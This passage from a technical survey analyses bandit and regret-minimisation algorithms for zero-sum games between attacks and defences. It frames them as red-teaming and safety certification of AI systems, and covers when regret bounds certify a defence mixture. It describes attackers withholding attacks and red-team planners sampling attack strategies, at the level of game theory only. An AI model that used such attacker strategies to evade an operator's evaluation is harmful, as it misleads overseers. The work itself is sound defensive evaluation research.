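Suppose the entry is really 1 and the attacker uses attack 2 every time. In half of the trials the defender draws a 0 and tosses a coin to choose a defence, so it uses defence 2 in a quarter of all trials. Defence 1 would have stopped half of the attacks in those trials, but defence 2 stops none, so the average loss is 0.125 per trial, or 1,250 attacks in 10,000 trials and 125,000 in a million. The loss keeps growing at this rate because only attack 1 could reveal the missing entry, and the attacker never uses it.

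UCB puts a high number in the unknown cell, uses defence 1 every time and loses nothing. If the entry were 0, an attacker could exploit this choice only by using attack 1, which would reveal the entry. A Thompson draw is sometimes pessimistic, and the defender can then lose payoff without learning anything. In an ordinary bandit problem this can't go on for long, because choosing an option always gives information about it.

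*Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a second example, without a specially built prior. The learner gets 1 if its action matches the opponent's and 1 − Δ if it doesn't, and the opponent always plays a best response. The learner feeds Thompson draws into regret matching, a rule that weights each action by how much better it would have done so far. With a probability that doesn't shrink over time, the learner settles permanently on one row and the opponent on the column that hurts it. The learner then loses Δ per trial compared with the other row, and Δ/2 compared with the value of the game. The paper's remedy is to draw several samples for each entry and build an optimistic estimate from them.

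Red-teaming tools do use Thompson sampling. For example, one of the planners in *RedTWIZ* starts with a uniform prior on each attack strategy's success rate and updates it after every attempt. The counterexample can't arise against a target that never changes, because each attempt gives evidence about the success rate of the attack it uses. If the defender responds, the sampling rule matters less than the tool's storing only one success rate per attack.

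An evaluator in a test bed is in a better position, because no opponent can withhold a column when a single learner controls both sides. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study such a learner, who draws one payoff matrix per trial and uses it to choose both sides' mixed strategies. They prove that, for any fixed game with a unique saddle point, the duality gap summed over T trials grows no faster than √T.

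### K-learning and randomised optimism

O'Donoghue and colleagues also analyse K-learning, a Bayesian algorithm that doesn't draw matrices, so it avoids pessimistic draws. For each defence, it computes the logarithm of the average exponential of the payoff over every matrix the defender still considers possible. This score is never below the average payoff and rises with uncertainty, so it works like the average plus a bonus for uncertainty. The algorithm solves a convex optimisation problem to find the attack mixture and the scale at which to compute the scores, then plays each defence with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. In the counterexample, it always uses defence 1.

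Its regret is at most 2√(mkT log m (1 + log T)), averaged over matrices drawn from the defender's prior. Over 10,000 trials, the bound is 0.11 per trial for a 2×2 matrix and 2.2 for a 20×20 one. This is a weaker guarantee than UCB's because it holds only on average over the prior. The matrix the operator faces may have higher regret than the average, or the prior may be wrong.

*Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (O'Donoghue and Lattimore, 2021) defines an optimistic score for every mixture and proves a √T regret bound for any Bayesian algorithm whose mixture always scores at least the expected value of the game. The coin toss fails this condition in the rescaled counterexample, where it scores only 0.25 and the expected value is 0.375, midway between 0.5 and 0.25. The paper's algorithm plays the mixture with the highest score. K-learning is the special case in which all actions share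 one scale.

*Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, 2025) combines randomness with optimism by borrowing mutation and selection from evolutionary algorithms. For an m×m matrix, mutation adds to each cell's average a normally distributed amount with mean √(c log(2m²T²)/(n + 1)) and standard deviation 1/n. The learner solves the mutated matrix and switches to the new mixture only if it does strictly better on that matrix than its current mixture does. Because the added amount is centred on a bonus, the estimates rarely fall below the true payoffs.

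For c of at least 8, Lin states a regret bound of 2√(2cm²T log(2m²T²)), which at c = 8 is four times the published bound for UCB. The proof has a gap because it assumes the random amounts average out to zero, but the algorithm picks its mixture after drawing them and favours rows where they came out high. The random amounts shrink as 1/n, faster than the bonus, so the √T rate probably still holds, but the constant is unproven.

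### What happens in experiments

A worst-case bound is a poor guide to which algorithm does best in an ordinary game, and in experiments the algorithms often rank in the reverse order of their bounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues generated a random game with ten actions for the learner and five for the opponent, and ran 1,000 trials with each of 100 random seeds. One opponent drew its moves from a mixture that changed at random every 50 trials. The other knew the payoff matrix and the learner's mixture, and always chose the reply that was worst for the learner. The payoffs in this game are not probabilities and can be negative.

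| Algorithm | Mean payoff, changing opponent | Trials below zero | Mean payoff, worst reply | Trials below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-learning | 0.94 | 0.7% | 0.42 | 5.1% |
| UCB for matrices | 1.00 | 3.4% | 0.30 | 18.8% |
| Exp3 | 1.09 | 9.0% | 0.18 | 19.5% |
| Thompson sampling for matrices | 0.79 | 2.3% | 0.03 | 37.4% |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 1.16 | 15.9% | −1.70 | 100% |
| Ordinary UCB | 1.27 | 14.1% | −1.71 | 100% |

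The methods in the last two rows treat the game as a plain bandit problem, as the planners in *RedTWIZ* do. They earned the most against an opponent that didn't react, but lost every trial against one that did. This was true of both Thompson sampling and UCB.

Exp3 has the best guarantee for large matrices but did worse than UCB and K-learning against the worst reply. In rock-paper-scissors with noisy payoffs, again over 1,000 rounds and 100 seeds, UCB and K-learning each beat Exp3 head to head. O'Donoghue and colleagues explain that Exp3 ignores the structure of the matrix, so it can't quickly discard actions that no plausible equilibrium uses. They add that it tends to specialise. If the opponent plays scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, Exp3 drifts to playing only rock, while UCB learns to play all three moves equally and stays safe if the opponent changes. UCB has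 this advantage only if it sees every column often. In the running example, where attack 1 was rare, it settled on defence 2 alone.

Thompson sampling did well in rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself but did badly against an opponent that chose the most damaging reply. O'Donoghue and Lattimore found the same pattern on a random 50×50 game with eight seeds. Their own algorithm came first in both settings of that game, and K-learning came second.

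Lin compared the co-evolutionary algorithm with UCB, Exp3 and an Exp3 variant, using 50 seeds and up to 3,000 rounds. In rock-paper-scissors it led UCB by 5 to 10 points after round 2,000, but with c = 2, which is outside the theorem's range. In a game won by the player whose bit string has more 1s, with 4 to 128 actions per side, it beat all three alternatives at every size by 16 to 390 points. Those runs used c = 8, which makes its average bonus about twice UCB's. The larger test games all have a pure saddle point, so the results on them don't show whether the algorithm finds a good mixture. Lin also didn't test it against an opponent who always makes the reply that is worst for the algorithm, the case the theorem addresses.

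For Thompson sampling in a test bed, Abe and colleagues compute the exact rate at which the total duality gap grows in the long run. This rate depends only on the noise and the saddle-point mixtures. In the running example it is 4.65σ√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 trials, the formula gives a combined shortfall of 0.023 per trial for the two players. UCB's published bound is 0.18 per trial for the defender alone. In two test games with mixed saddle points, the measured gap approached the predicted rate within 100,000 trials. Thompson sampling also finished with the smallest average gap in all six of their test games, ahead of UCB applied to both players, although they hadn't tuned UCB's bonus.

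The 0.023 is a forecast for an average run, assuming normally distributed noise, a unique saddle point and one learner controlling both sides. An evaluator can use it to plan a test. It offers no protection on a live system, where the attacker can keep attack 1 in reserve and the same algorithm has no guarantee.

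## When does regret grow only logarithmically?

A learner can sometimes do much better on one fixed payoff matrix than the √T bounds, which must hold for every matrix. In an ordinary bandit problem, for example, a learner that has found the best option can keep using it and lose almost nothing more, so its regret grows only as log T. Increasing T from 10,000 trials to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5.

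Games with a mixed saddle point are harder because the defender has to find the right probability, not just the right option. In the running example, with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), the defender should use defence 1 a third of the time. If it uses defence 1 with probability 1/3 + u instead, an attacker can reduce its expected payoff to 0.70 − 0.3|u|. An estimate from t trials typically has an error of order 1/√t, and losses of that size add up to order √T over T trials. To do better, the defender must keep this error from causing a loss in every trial.

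### Why the usual methods stay at √T

Maiti and colleagues prove that several standard methods do keep paying, even on 2×2 matrices whose entries are far apart.

Hedge, a full-information relative of Exp3, ignores which attack each defence faced. Suppose the payoff matrix has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1), so the value is 0.5 and the defender should use defence 1 two thirds of the time. If the attacker chooses each attack with probability 1/2, each defence stops half of the attacks, so Hedge uses them equally. The attacker can then raise the probability of attack 1 by 1/(100√T). That change is too small for the defender to detect in T trials, but it lowers the defender's total payoff by about √T/400.

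Playing the saddle point of the average observed matrix fails too. Suppose the estimates in the running example are 0.03 too low for attack 1 and 0.03 too high for attack 2. The defender then uses defence 1 with probability 0.43, and an attacker who always uses attack 2 holds the defender to 0.67. A long run of attack 2 suggests that the mixture is wrong, but this method ignores it. Maiti and colleagues show that any method that ignores the attacker's moves has √T regret on some 2×2 matrix, even if it gets a noisy reading of every cell after every trial.

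UCB records the attacks but reacts too slowly. In the counterexample, the payoff matrix has 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and there is no noise. For the first half of the test, the attacker stays close to its saddle-point mixture, so visits to the four cells are in the ratio 1:2:2:4 and their bonuses are unequal. The unequal bonuses push the probability of defence 1 below its correct value by order √(log T/T). The attacker then switches to attack 1. Each trial after that moves UCB's mixture by only about T^(−3/2), so the error lasts for a constant fraction of the test and the regret is of order √(T log T).

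These proofs establish how fast regret grows, but the minimum losses they guarantee can be tiny. For Hedge, √T/400 is only 0.25 attacks over 10,000 trials and 2.5 attacks over a million. An evaluator wouldn't give up a simple method because of that loss alone.

### Correcting the mixture as attacks arrive

The algorithm that Maiti and colleagues propose starts from an estimated mixture and, after each attack, moves it slightly towards the defences that do better against that attack. The running example shows why this works. With u as above, the defender earns 0.70 + 0.3u against attack 1 and 0.70 − 0.3u against attack 2. Let attack 1 raise u by 0.3η and attack 2 lower it by 0.3η, where η is a small step size. Squaring the new u and rearranging gives, for either attack,

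payoff − 0.70 = (u_new² − u_old²)/(2η) − 0.045η.

When we add this up over n trials, the intermediate squares cancel. Whatever order the attacks come in, the regret is at most

u₀²/(2η) + 0.045ηn,

where u₀ is the error at the start.

Suppose the initial error is 0.02 and η is 1/10,000. Over the next 10,000 trials, the defender loses at most about 2 attacks. A defender who kept the initial mixture fixed could lose 0.006 per trial, or 60 attacks over the same period. The attacker can exploit the error only by repeating attack 2, and about 670 repetitions are enough to correct it. If the attacker continues after that, the defender earns more than the value of the game.

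This calculation assumes that the defender knows the gap of 0.3. The real algorithm uses estimated gaps and keeps the mixture inside a small box around its starting point. The estimation errors provably add only a limited amount of regret per stage. Each stage lasts as long as all the trials before it, so there are about log T stages. Each stage adds regret of order log T, so the total is of order log² T. Before the first stage, the defender plays the saddle point of the average matrix until it can tell which defences and attacks the true saddle point uses.

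With full information, logarithmic regret is possible for matrices of any size. The constant in the proven bound includes a factor of k²·k!, where k is the number of defences in the saddle-point mixture. This factor is about 363 million for k = 10, but it may be mostly an artifact of the proof. Maiti and colleagues saw no such growth in experiments on diagonal matrices with up to 100 defences and 10 million trials, and their algorithm beat both Hedge and the average-matrix method as the tests got longer.

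Under bandit feedback, attackers can also deny the defender data on a column by not playing it. For 2×2 matrices, the solution is to pick mixtures that lose nothing while a column is being withheld. Suppose the defender has tossed a coin between its defences long enough to learn that defence 2 is better against attack 2. It can now use defence 2 for as long as attackers stick to attack 2, because the best entry in a column is never below the value of the game. When attack 1 appears, the defender tosses a coin for one trial to get data on the missing column, and then goes back to defence 2. Attackers therefore can't do damage without giving the defender the data it needs.

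The resulting Nash regret is at most

c₁ log T/Δ³ + c₂ log² T/Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. In tests of up to 100 million trials against three kinds of opponent, the algorithm's regret curve flattened on a log-log plot, while those of UCB and Exp3 approached √T growth.

These guarantees do not extend to external regret. For any 2×2 matrix with a unique, fully mixed saddle point, Maiti and colleagues prove that some attacker can make even a defender who knows the matrix incur external regret of order √T. They leave open whether one algorithm can achieve both polylogarithmic Nash regret and √T external regret.

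### When one learner runs each side

In a test bed, the evaluator can give each side its own learning algorithm. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* analyses this set-up with Tsallis-INF, a bandit algorithm that Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin published in 2021. Neither side needs to see the other's actions. Like Exp3, the algorithm estimates each action's total payoff and turns these totals into probabilities. In Tsallis-INF, an action's probability is proportional to the inverse square of how far its total lies below a common reference level, whereas in Exp3 it falls exponentially as the total drops.

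Each side's regret is then at most of order √(T(a + b − 2)) plus a logarithmic term, where a and b are the numbers of defences and attacks in the saddle-point mixtures. With a unique pure saddle point, a = b = 1 and only the logarithmic term remains. The running example has a = b = 2, so its bound keeps a √(2T) term and is no better than the general bound. For a 20×20 matrix whose saddle point uses only two defences and two attacks, the square-root term would shrink by a factor of about 3, from √(20T) to √(2T).

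For games with a pure saddle point, no algorithm can improve on the logarithmic bound by more than a constant factor, even if it controls both sides. After enough trials, the pair of actions that Tsallis-INF plays most often is the saddle point with probability at least 3/4, and taking a majority vote over repeated runs raises that probability. But the number of trials needed depends on the gaps between payoffs in the matrix, so the evaluator has to know those gaps roughly in advance.

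Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, run into the same difficulty with a simpler method. Their evaluator controls both sides, tries every pair k times, and then commits to the pure saddle point of the estimated matrix. For two defences and a single attack, they recommend

k = (16σ²/Δ²) log(Δ²T/16σ²),

where σ measures the noise and Δ is the gap between the defences. With yes/no outcomes, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 trials, k is about 1,290. An evaluator who knew the gap in advance would have had less need for the test. Their second algorithm avoids this by starting with a large guess for the gap, lowering it step by step, and dropping pairs that can't be close to a saddle point. Its regret is of order log(TΔ²)/Δ. Both methods assume a pure saddle point, so neither works for the running example.

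### Against any attacker, with a lower benchmark

Real attackers don't run Tsallis-INF, so a defender needs guarantees that hold against any attacker. Ito and colleagues proved such guarantees at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory for a defender who runs Tsallis-INF and sees only the outcomes. The guarantees bound pure-strategy maximin regret, which compares the defender with the best single defence rather than with the value of the game.

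If the matrix has no pure saddle point, their proof takes only a few lines. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the external regret of Tsallis-INF is at most 8√(mT) + 2, where m is the number of defences, and Nash regret is never larger than external regret. The best single defence guarantees less than the value of the game by some gap Δ per trial, so

pure-strategy maximin regret ≤ 8√(mT) + 2 − ΔT.

The square-root term dominates at first and the linear term later. The right side reaches its maximum of 16m/Δ + 2 at T = 16m/Δ², so the regret never exceeds this constant.

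In the running example, m = 2 and Δ = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.1, so the constant is 322 attacks. The bound peaks at 3,200 trials and falls to 133 by 10,000. After about 12,840 trials it is negative, so the defender is sure to beat the best single defence on average. Rescaling the payoffs to use the whole range from −1 to 1 reduces the constant from 322 to 81.

This number is usable, but it comes from giving the defender an easier benchmark, not from faster learning. Ito and colleagues point out that the argument works for any algorithm with external regret of order √(mT). In the running example, even a coin toss stops at least 65% of attacks, so it beats the 60% benchmark from the first trial.

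If the matrix has a strict pure saddle point, where either side does strictly worse by deviating alone, the two benchmarks coincide and the result says more. The regret is then of order

(1/Δ_c) × Σ log T/Δ_i,

where Δ_i is what the defender loses by switching to defence i at the saddle point and Δ_c is the least the attacker loses by switching attacks. An attacker can confuse the defender by deviating from the saddle point, but pays at least Δ_c each time.

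The bound's large constants are a problem here. In the earlier variant of the running example, where defence 1 stops attack 2 with probability 0.85 and the saddle point is pure, both gaps are 0.05. Even with rescaled payoffs, the explicit bound is about 200,000 attacks for a test of 10,000 trials, and it drops below the √T bound only after about 7 billion trials. Ito and colleagues say they did not try to optimise their constants, so the true regret is probably much lower. However, they show that the product of the two gaps has to appear. When the gaps are small, every algorithm that sees only outcomes has, on some 2×2 matrix, regret of at least order √T in short tests and at least order 1/(Δ_r Δ_c) once √T exceeds that value, where Δ_r is the defender's smallest gap.

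### What the defender gains by seeing the attack

When a pure saddle point isn't strict, a defender who sees only outcomes can't escape √T regret at all. In terms of probabilities, Ito and colleagues use this matrix:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defence 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the test has 10,000 trials and the attacker uses attack 2 in one trial out of a hundred. Defence 1 stops 50% of attempts overall and defence 2 stops 49.5%. A defender who sees only the outcomes needs on the order of 10,000 trials to tell the defences apart, which is the whole test. If it uses them equally often, it lets through about 25 more attacks than if it had always used defence 1. In a test of T trials, this number grows as √T if the attacker uses attack 2 in a fraction 1/√T of them. A defender who also sees which attack was used can ignore attack 1, because both defences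 stop it equally often. Defence 1 stops half of the attempts with attack 2 and defence 2 stops none, so a dozen or so trials with that attack are enough to tell the defences apart.

Ito and colleagues use this information in Maximin-UCB, which builds the same kind of optimistic matrix as UCB but plays the best single defence in it rather than the best mixture. Its pure-strategy maximin regret is at most of order log T/Δ_ij, summed over the cells whose payoff falls short of the benchmark v, where Δ_ij is the shortfall. The published constant is 6, but the proof leaves out the error in the average itself. Including that error raises the constant to 24, though rescaling yes/no payoffs brings it back to 6.

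In the running example, the only cell below 0.60 is defence 1 against attack 2, which falls short by 0.1. Maximin-UCB's bound at 10,000 trials is about 557 attacks. In the version with the pure saddle point, it is about 1,330, compared with 200,000 for the logarithmic bound when the attacks aren't observed. But if some irrelevant cell is only just below the benchmark, Maximin-UCB's bound becomes very large, while Tsallis-INF's can stay small.

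In a test bed, the evaluator sends the attacks and so knows which one it used, while the operator of a live system has to work this out from the logs. The theorems require a label identifying the attack only after the attempt, so the operator can use the whole conversation and the outcome to assign it. But every attempt needs a label, including the failed ones, which are the easiest to miss because a blocked attack can look like an ordinary refused request.

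Suppose the operator leaves half of the stopped attempts with attack 2 out of its records and records everything else correctly. Defence 1 then appears to stop 33% of them instead of 50%, and defence 2 67% instead of 80%. The operator would calculate that it should use defence 1 about 11% of the time. That mixture guarantees only 0.63, and more data with the same recording error won't improve it.

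Randomly mixing up the two labels does less harm if attackers use both attacks equally often. If 10% of the attempts at each attack get the wrong label, the calculated mixture is still 1/3, although the smallest gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16 and learning takes longer. But if attack 1 is nine times as common as attack 2, half of the attempts labelled as attack 2 are really attack 1, and both defences seem to stop 70% of the attempts with that label. The operator also needs a label for methods that aren't on its list, since putting them in the nearest existing column changes that column's payoffs.

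### Withheld attacks in larger matrices

In September 2026, Zhang proved the first polylogarithmic bound on Nash regret for arbitrary matrices with bandit feedback, using an algorithm named Optimistic Payoff Balancing (OPB). A defender that runs OPB and sees the attacks has Nash regret of at most C(A) log²(eT) for any finite payoff matrix A, any attacker and any T, where C(A) is finite and depends only on A.

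OPB handles withheld attacks by setting a cell's payoff to 1, the highest possible, until the cell has h observations. After that it uses the observed average. Suppose attackers in the running example use only attack 2 until the defender knows that column. The filled-in matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.8), and its value is 0.80. Replacing unknown payoffs with 1 never lowers the value, so a defender who plays well on the filled-in matrix loses nothing while attack 1 is withheld. If attackers use attack 1 again, the defender loses at most the difference between 1 and the true payoff on each trial, and only until the cell has h observations. Attackers can delay these losses, but the total over all four cells is at most (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)h = 1.2h attacks.

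For the known cells, OPB corrects its mixture after each attack, much as in the calculation with u above. This is harder in a larger matrix because the defender knows some columns far better than others. At a saddle-point mixture, all the attacks that hold the defender down to the value have equal payoffs, so the differences between their columns should average to zero. OPB works with these differences. It takes the best-measured ones first, skips any that the others already determine, and allows larger adjustments where the estimates are less certain. If noise alone could explain an attack's estimated effect on a difference, OPB treats that effect as zero. Whenever a cell's count reaches h, 2h, 4h and so on, the algorithm rebuilds everything from the latest averages. There are order log T rebuilds, and each period between them adds regret of order log T.

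The threshold h is large. OPB runs in blocks of 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 trials and discards its data between blocks, so the length of the test doesn't have to be set in advance. In the fifth block, which begins at trial 279, h is 4,982 for a 2×2 matrix. Until a cell reaches that number, all four entries of the filled-in matrix are 1, and the algorithm chooses either defence with equal probability. This continues for roughly the first 10,000 trials in every 2×2 game. It adds at most 500 attacks to the regret in the running example, but about 5,000 if one defence stops everything and the other nothing, a difference that a person reading the log would spot within a few dozen trials. An evaluator who fixed the length at 10,000 in advance could run a single block with h = 3,594, which isn't much better.

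### The running example in numbers

The smallest gap in the running example is 0.2, between the two entries for defence 2. The table compares bounds on the number of extra successful attacks relative to the value of the game. The second row uses 1 for both unknown constants, c₁ and c₂.

| | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, published √T bound | 1,810 | 6,340 |
| log T/Δ³ + log² T/Δ² | 3,270 | 4,750 |
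| Tsallis-INF, √T bound for payoffs from 0 to 1 | 567 | 1,790 |
| Coin toss, actual worst case | 500 | 5,000 |

The logarithmic formula starts above the UCB bound and drops below it just before 50,000 trials. It takes about 1.4 million trials to drop below the √T bound for Tsallis-INF, which doesn't require the defender to see the attacks.

Setting the constants to 1 also makes the guarantee look better than it is. In the 2×2 algorithm of Maiti and colleagues, the opening coin-toss phase ends only when both cells of some column have at least 128 log(T²)/g² observations, where g is the difference between the two cells' payoffs. Here g = 0.3 for both columns, so a test of 10,000 trials would need about 26,200 observations in each of two cells. The algorithm would therefore toss a coin for the whole test and never reach the part that makes its regret logarithmic. It would lose at most 500 attacks,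 far fewer than the formula allows.

The evaluator also can't calculate these bounds in advance, because they depend on the matrix it is trying to learn. For 2×2 games, it can estimate Δ as it goes. After 2,500 trials in each cell, it would know the gap of 0.2 to within about 0.025, and the formula would give a value between 2,480 and 4,490, still without the real constants. For larger matrices, Zhang proves that C(A) is finite but gives no formula for it, and in the proof this constant also includes all the losses from tests that are too short. Two matrices that look the same after 50,000 trials can have very different values of C(A) if one contains a gap too small to detect yet. An evaluator therefore can't use the log² T rate to decide when to stop testing, though it can at least calculate a √T bound beforehand from the size of the matrix and the number of trials.

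## What can regret bounds certify about a model's safety?

Regret compares a player's result with the best possible one, which may itself be bad. If both defences stopped only 10% of attempts at every attack, each entry of the payoff matrix would be 0.1, and every way of playing would have zero regret under all the one-player definitions, even though the operator would let through 90% of attempts. A safety certificate has to guarantee that a defence stops some minimum share of attempts, whichever listed attack is used. Whether a regret bound provides that guarantee depends on whose regret it limits.

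### The defender's regret gives only a ceiling

Let P be the defender's expected total payoff over T trials, and suppose a theorem limits the defender's Nash regret to B. Then T·V − P ≤ B, so

V ≤ P/T + B/T.

This is an upper bound on the value of the game, and the true value can be anywhere below it. A defender may score well because its defences are good or because the attackers were weak, and a bound on its own regret can't show which.

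Suppose an operator runs Tsallis-INF on the running example, with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), and outsiders use only attack 2 for 10,000 trials. The defender settles on defence 2 and stops, say, 79% of attempts. Its regret is at most 567 attacks, or about 0.06 per trial, so V is at most 0.85. If both defences instead stopped attack 1 only 5% of the time, the logs would be exactly the same, because nobody used attack 1, but V would drop from 0.70 to 0.05. The defender's external regret wouldn't change, and its Nash regret would be about −7,400, which looks very good because neither measure penalises weakness against an attack nobody used.

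The ceiling can show when an operator needs better defences rather than a better way of choosing between them. If a defender with the same regret bound stopped only 40% of attempts on average, V would be at most 0.46, and no mixture of the listed defences could guarantee stopping more than 46% of attempts.

### The attacker's regret gives the floor

For the attacker the signs reverse. If its Nash regret is at most B′, then P − T·V ≤ B′, so

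V ≥ P/T − B′/T.

Failed attacks are evidence of safety only to the extent that the attacker would have found a better attack if one existed, which is what B′ measures.

This floor under V shows that some mixture of the defences reaches the level P/T − B′/T, but not which one. External regret is more useful here. Let x̄ be the average of the mixtures that the defender used over the T trials. Always using attack j would have held the total payoff to T times what x̄ earns against j. If the attacker's external regret is at most B′, then for every listed attack

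payoff of x̄ against that attack ≥ P/T − B′/T.

The operator can deploy x̄ and claim this level for it. The defender's regret doesn't appear in the formula, so the claim holds even if the defender chose its mixtures badly, though the level may then be low.

A safety certificate based on regret requires the evaluator to run the attacks itself, using an algorithm with a proven regret bound. Production logs aren't enough, however long they are, because nobody can prove a regret bound for outside attackers, who may be lazy or may be saving their best attack.

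### When the evaluator plays both sides

In a test bed the evaluator can give each side a learning algorithm and use both bounds at once. Let ȳ be the attacker's average mixture, B the limit on the defender's external regret and B′ the limit on the attacker's. Then

T · (best defence's payoff against ȳ) − P ≤ B,

P − T · (worst attack's payoff against x̄) ≤ B′.

Adding the two lines cancels P and leaves

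(best defence against ȳ) − (worst attack against x̄) ≤ (B + B′)/T.

The left side is the duality gap of (x̄, ȳ). The value V lies between its two terms, so x̄ guarantees at least V − (B + B′)/T. The attacker's bound therefore certifies how safe x̄ is, and the defender's bound limits how much safer any other mixture could be.

In the earlier ten-trial example, the evaluator always used defence 1 and alternated the attacks. The defender's external regret was 0 and the attacker's was 2.0, so the gap is (0 + 2.0)/10 = 0.20. This is the difference between the best defence's payoff against an even split of the attacks, 0.70, and the payoff that defence 1 guarantees, 0.50.

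When Tsallis-INF is run on payoffs between 0 and 1, the explicit constants that Ito and colleagues use limit each side's regret in a 20×20 game to at most 4√(20T) + 1 after T trials. The gap is then at most about 36/√T. This bound falls to 0.05 after roughly 510,000 trials, an average of fewer than 1,300 for each of the 400 cells.

### One run is not an average run

That calculation has a weakness because an evaluator runs the test once and gets one pair of average strategies. The regret bound for Tsallis-INF limits an expectation over the algorithm's random choices, so the identity in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* concerns the expected average strategies, which may differ from the pair the evaluator gets.

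The difference can be large. In the running example, a method might use only defence 1 in a third of its runs and only defence 2 in the rest. Its expected strategy would be (1/3, 2/3), exactly the defender's saddle-point mixture, but each run would give the operator a strategy that guarantees only 0.50 or 0.60.

Standard algorithms can have small expected regret and still do badly in a fixed share of runs. Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, studied Exp3 and INF, a fixed-rate relative of Tsallis-INF, on a problem with two options. In the first half, option 1 has a small loss in every trial and option 2 has none. In the second half, option 1 has no loss and option 2 loses 1 every time. Both algorithms estimate a loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the choice. These estimates are correct on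 average but can be huge for rare choices, so a few unlucky trials of option 1 in the first half can make its estimated loss so high that the algorithm never returns to it. For large enough T, some version of this problem gives regret of at least T/4 with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows. Expected regret stays small only because in other runs the algorithm switches in time and loses less than it would have by always choosing either option.

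For a red team, option 1 would be an attack that works only moderately well until the defence changes and then works every time. In a bad run, the algorithm would abandon this attack before the change and report a long string of failed attacks after it.

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, found a simple repair. His algorithm, Exp3-IX, adds a small constant to the probability before dividing by it, so rare choices can no longer produce enormous estimates. The estimates become slightly too low on average, but the actual regret of a single run then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

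regret ≤ 2√(2KT log K) + (√(2KT/log K) + 1) log(2/δ),

where K is the number of actions. With 20 actions, 10,000 trials and 95% confidence, this is about 3,540, or 0.35 per trial. The corresponding limit on expected regret for plain Exp3 is about 1,090. An evaluator who wants a statement about the test it actually ran pays about three times as much in the bound, and roughly ten times as much in trials for a given accuracy.

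Maiti and colleagues note that with m defences and k attacks, two copies of Exp3-IX, one per side, reach a gap of ε after about (m + k)/ε² trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. With Neu's constants and an allowance for random variation in the outcomes, a 20×20 game needs about 2.7 million trials before the evaluator can be 95% confident that the gap is at most 0.05. The certified strategies are the frequencies with which each side used its actions.

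### The strategy in use today

All of this concerns averages over the whole test. An operator who learns while the system is live also cares about the system's current mixture of defences, which theorists call the last iterate. The average can be at the saddle point even if the current mixture never comes near it. For example, a defender who uses only defence 1 every third day and only defence 2 on the other days has the right average, but an attacker who knows the schedule beats that defender every day.

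Averaging can also be awkward in practice. Averaging over a list of whole defences only requires counting how often each was used, but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that there is no obvious way to average strategies that are neural networks. An operator could keep every past version and draw one at random, but would then have to store and serve them all.

Fiegel and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges more slowly when the players can't see each other's actions. The running example shows why. At the saddle point, the attacker splits its attempts evenly, and each defence stops 70% of them. If defence 1's row were (1.0, 0.4) instead of (0.9, 0.5), each defence would still stop 70%, but the defender should use defence 1 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/3. A defender who sees only outcomes can't tell these matrices apart unless the attacker departs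 from the even split, but the last iterate can't converge unless the attacker stops doing this.

A rough calculation recovers the rates. Suppose two candidate matrices differ by ε and the attacker's mixture is g away from the saddle point. The outcomes then differ by order gε, so the defender can tell which matrix it faces only once T·g²ε² reaches some constant. If both players must be within about ε of the saddle point in every trial, g is also of order ε, and ε can't fall faster than T^(−1/4). If they only have to be that close in expectation, the attacker can play very badly in a small fraction ε of the trials and well in the others. The condition becomes T·ε·ε² ≥ constant, so ε can't fall faster than T^(−1/3).

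Average strategies converge at the rate T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and the number of actions, reaching a gap of 0.05 takes 400 trials at that rate, 8,000 at T^(−1/3) and 160,000 at T^(−1/4). The proven lower bounds on the gap are tiny. At 10,000 trials, the high-probability bound rules out only gaps below about 0.0004, so it limits the rate of convergence but doesn't let an evaluator predict how large the gap will be.

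*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm that converges at a rate of T^(−1/4) with high probability at every trial, without communication between the players or advance knowledge of the test's length. Fiegel and colleagues didn't compute its constants, which they expect to be high in theory but reasonable in practice.

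Seeing the opponent's actions removes the slowdown. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, May 2026) proves that two players who see each other's actions can shrink the last iterate's gap at a rate of T^(−1/2) with high probability. Observation lets them estimate the matrix cell by cell, but the result was still hard to get because, to judge a defence, the evaluator has to try it against the attack that beats it, and that pair may be far from the saddle point. A method that discards bad pairs early loses the data it needs to judge the good ones. Mixing the best current estimate with a little uniform exploration keeps producing that data but, in the paper's analysis, achieves only a T^(−1/4) rate. The paper's algorithm works in stages of doubling length. At the start of each stage, it solves the estimated game with a penalty that grows without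 limit as any action's probability approaches zero. This keeps every action in play, with worse-looking actions played less often.

Their bound scales as d²/√T for d actions per player. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, September 2026) reduced this to √(d/T), up to logarithmic factors, which no algorithm can improve on in the worst case. With 20 actions, the number of trials needed to reach a given gap falls by a factor of 8,000, ignoring constants.

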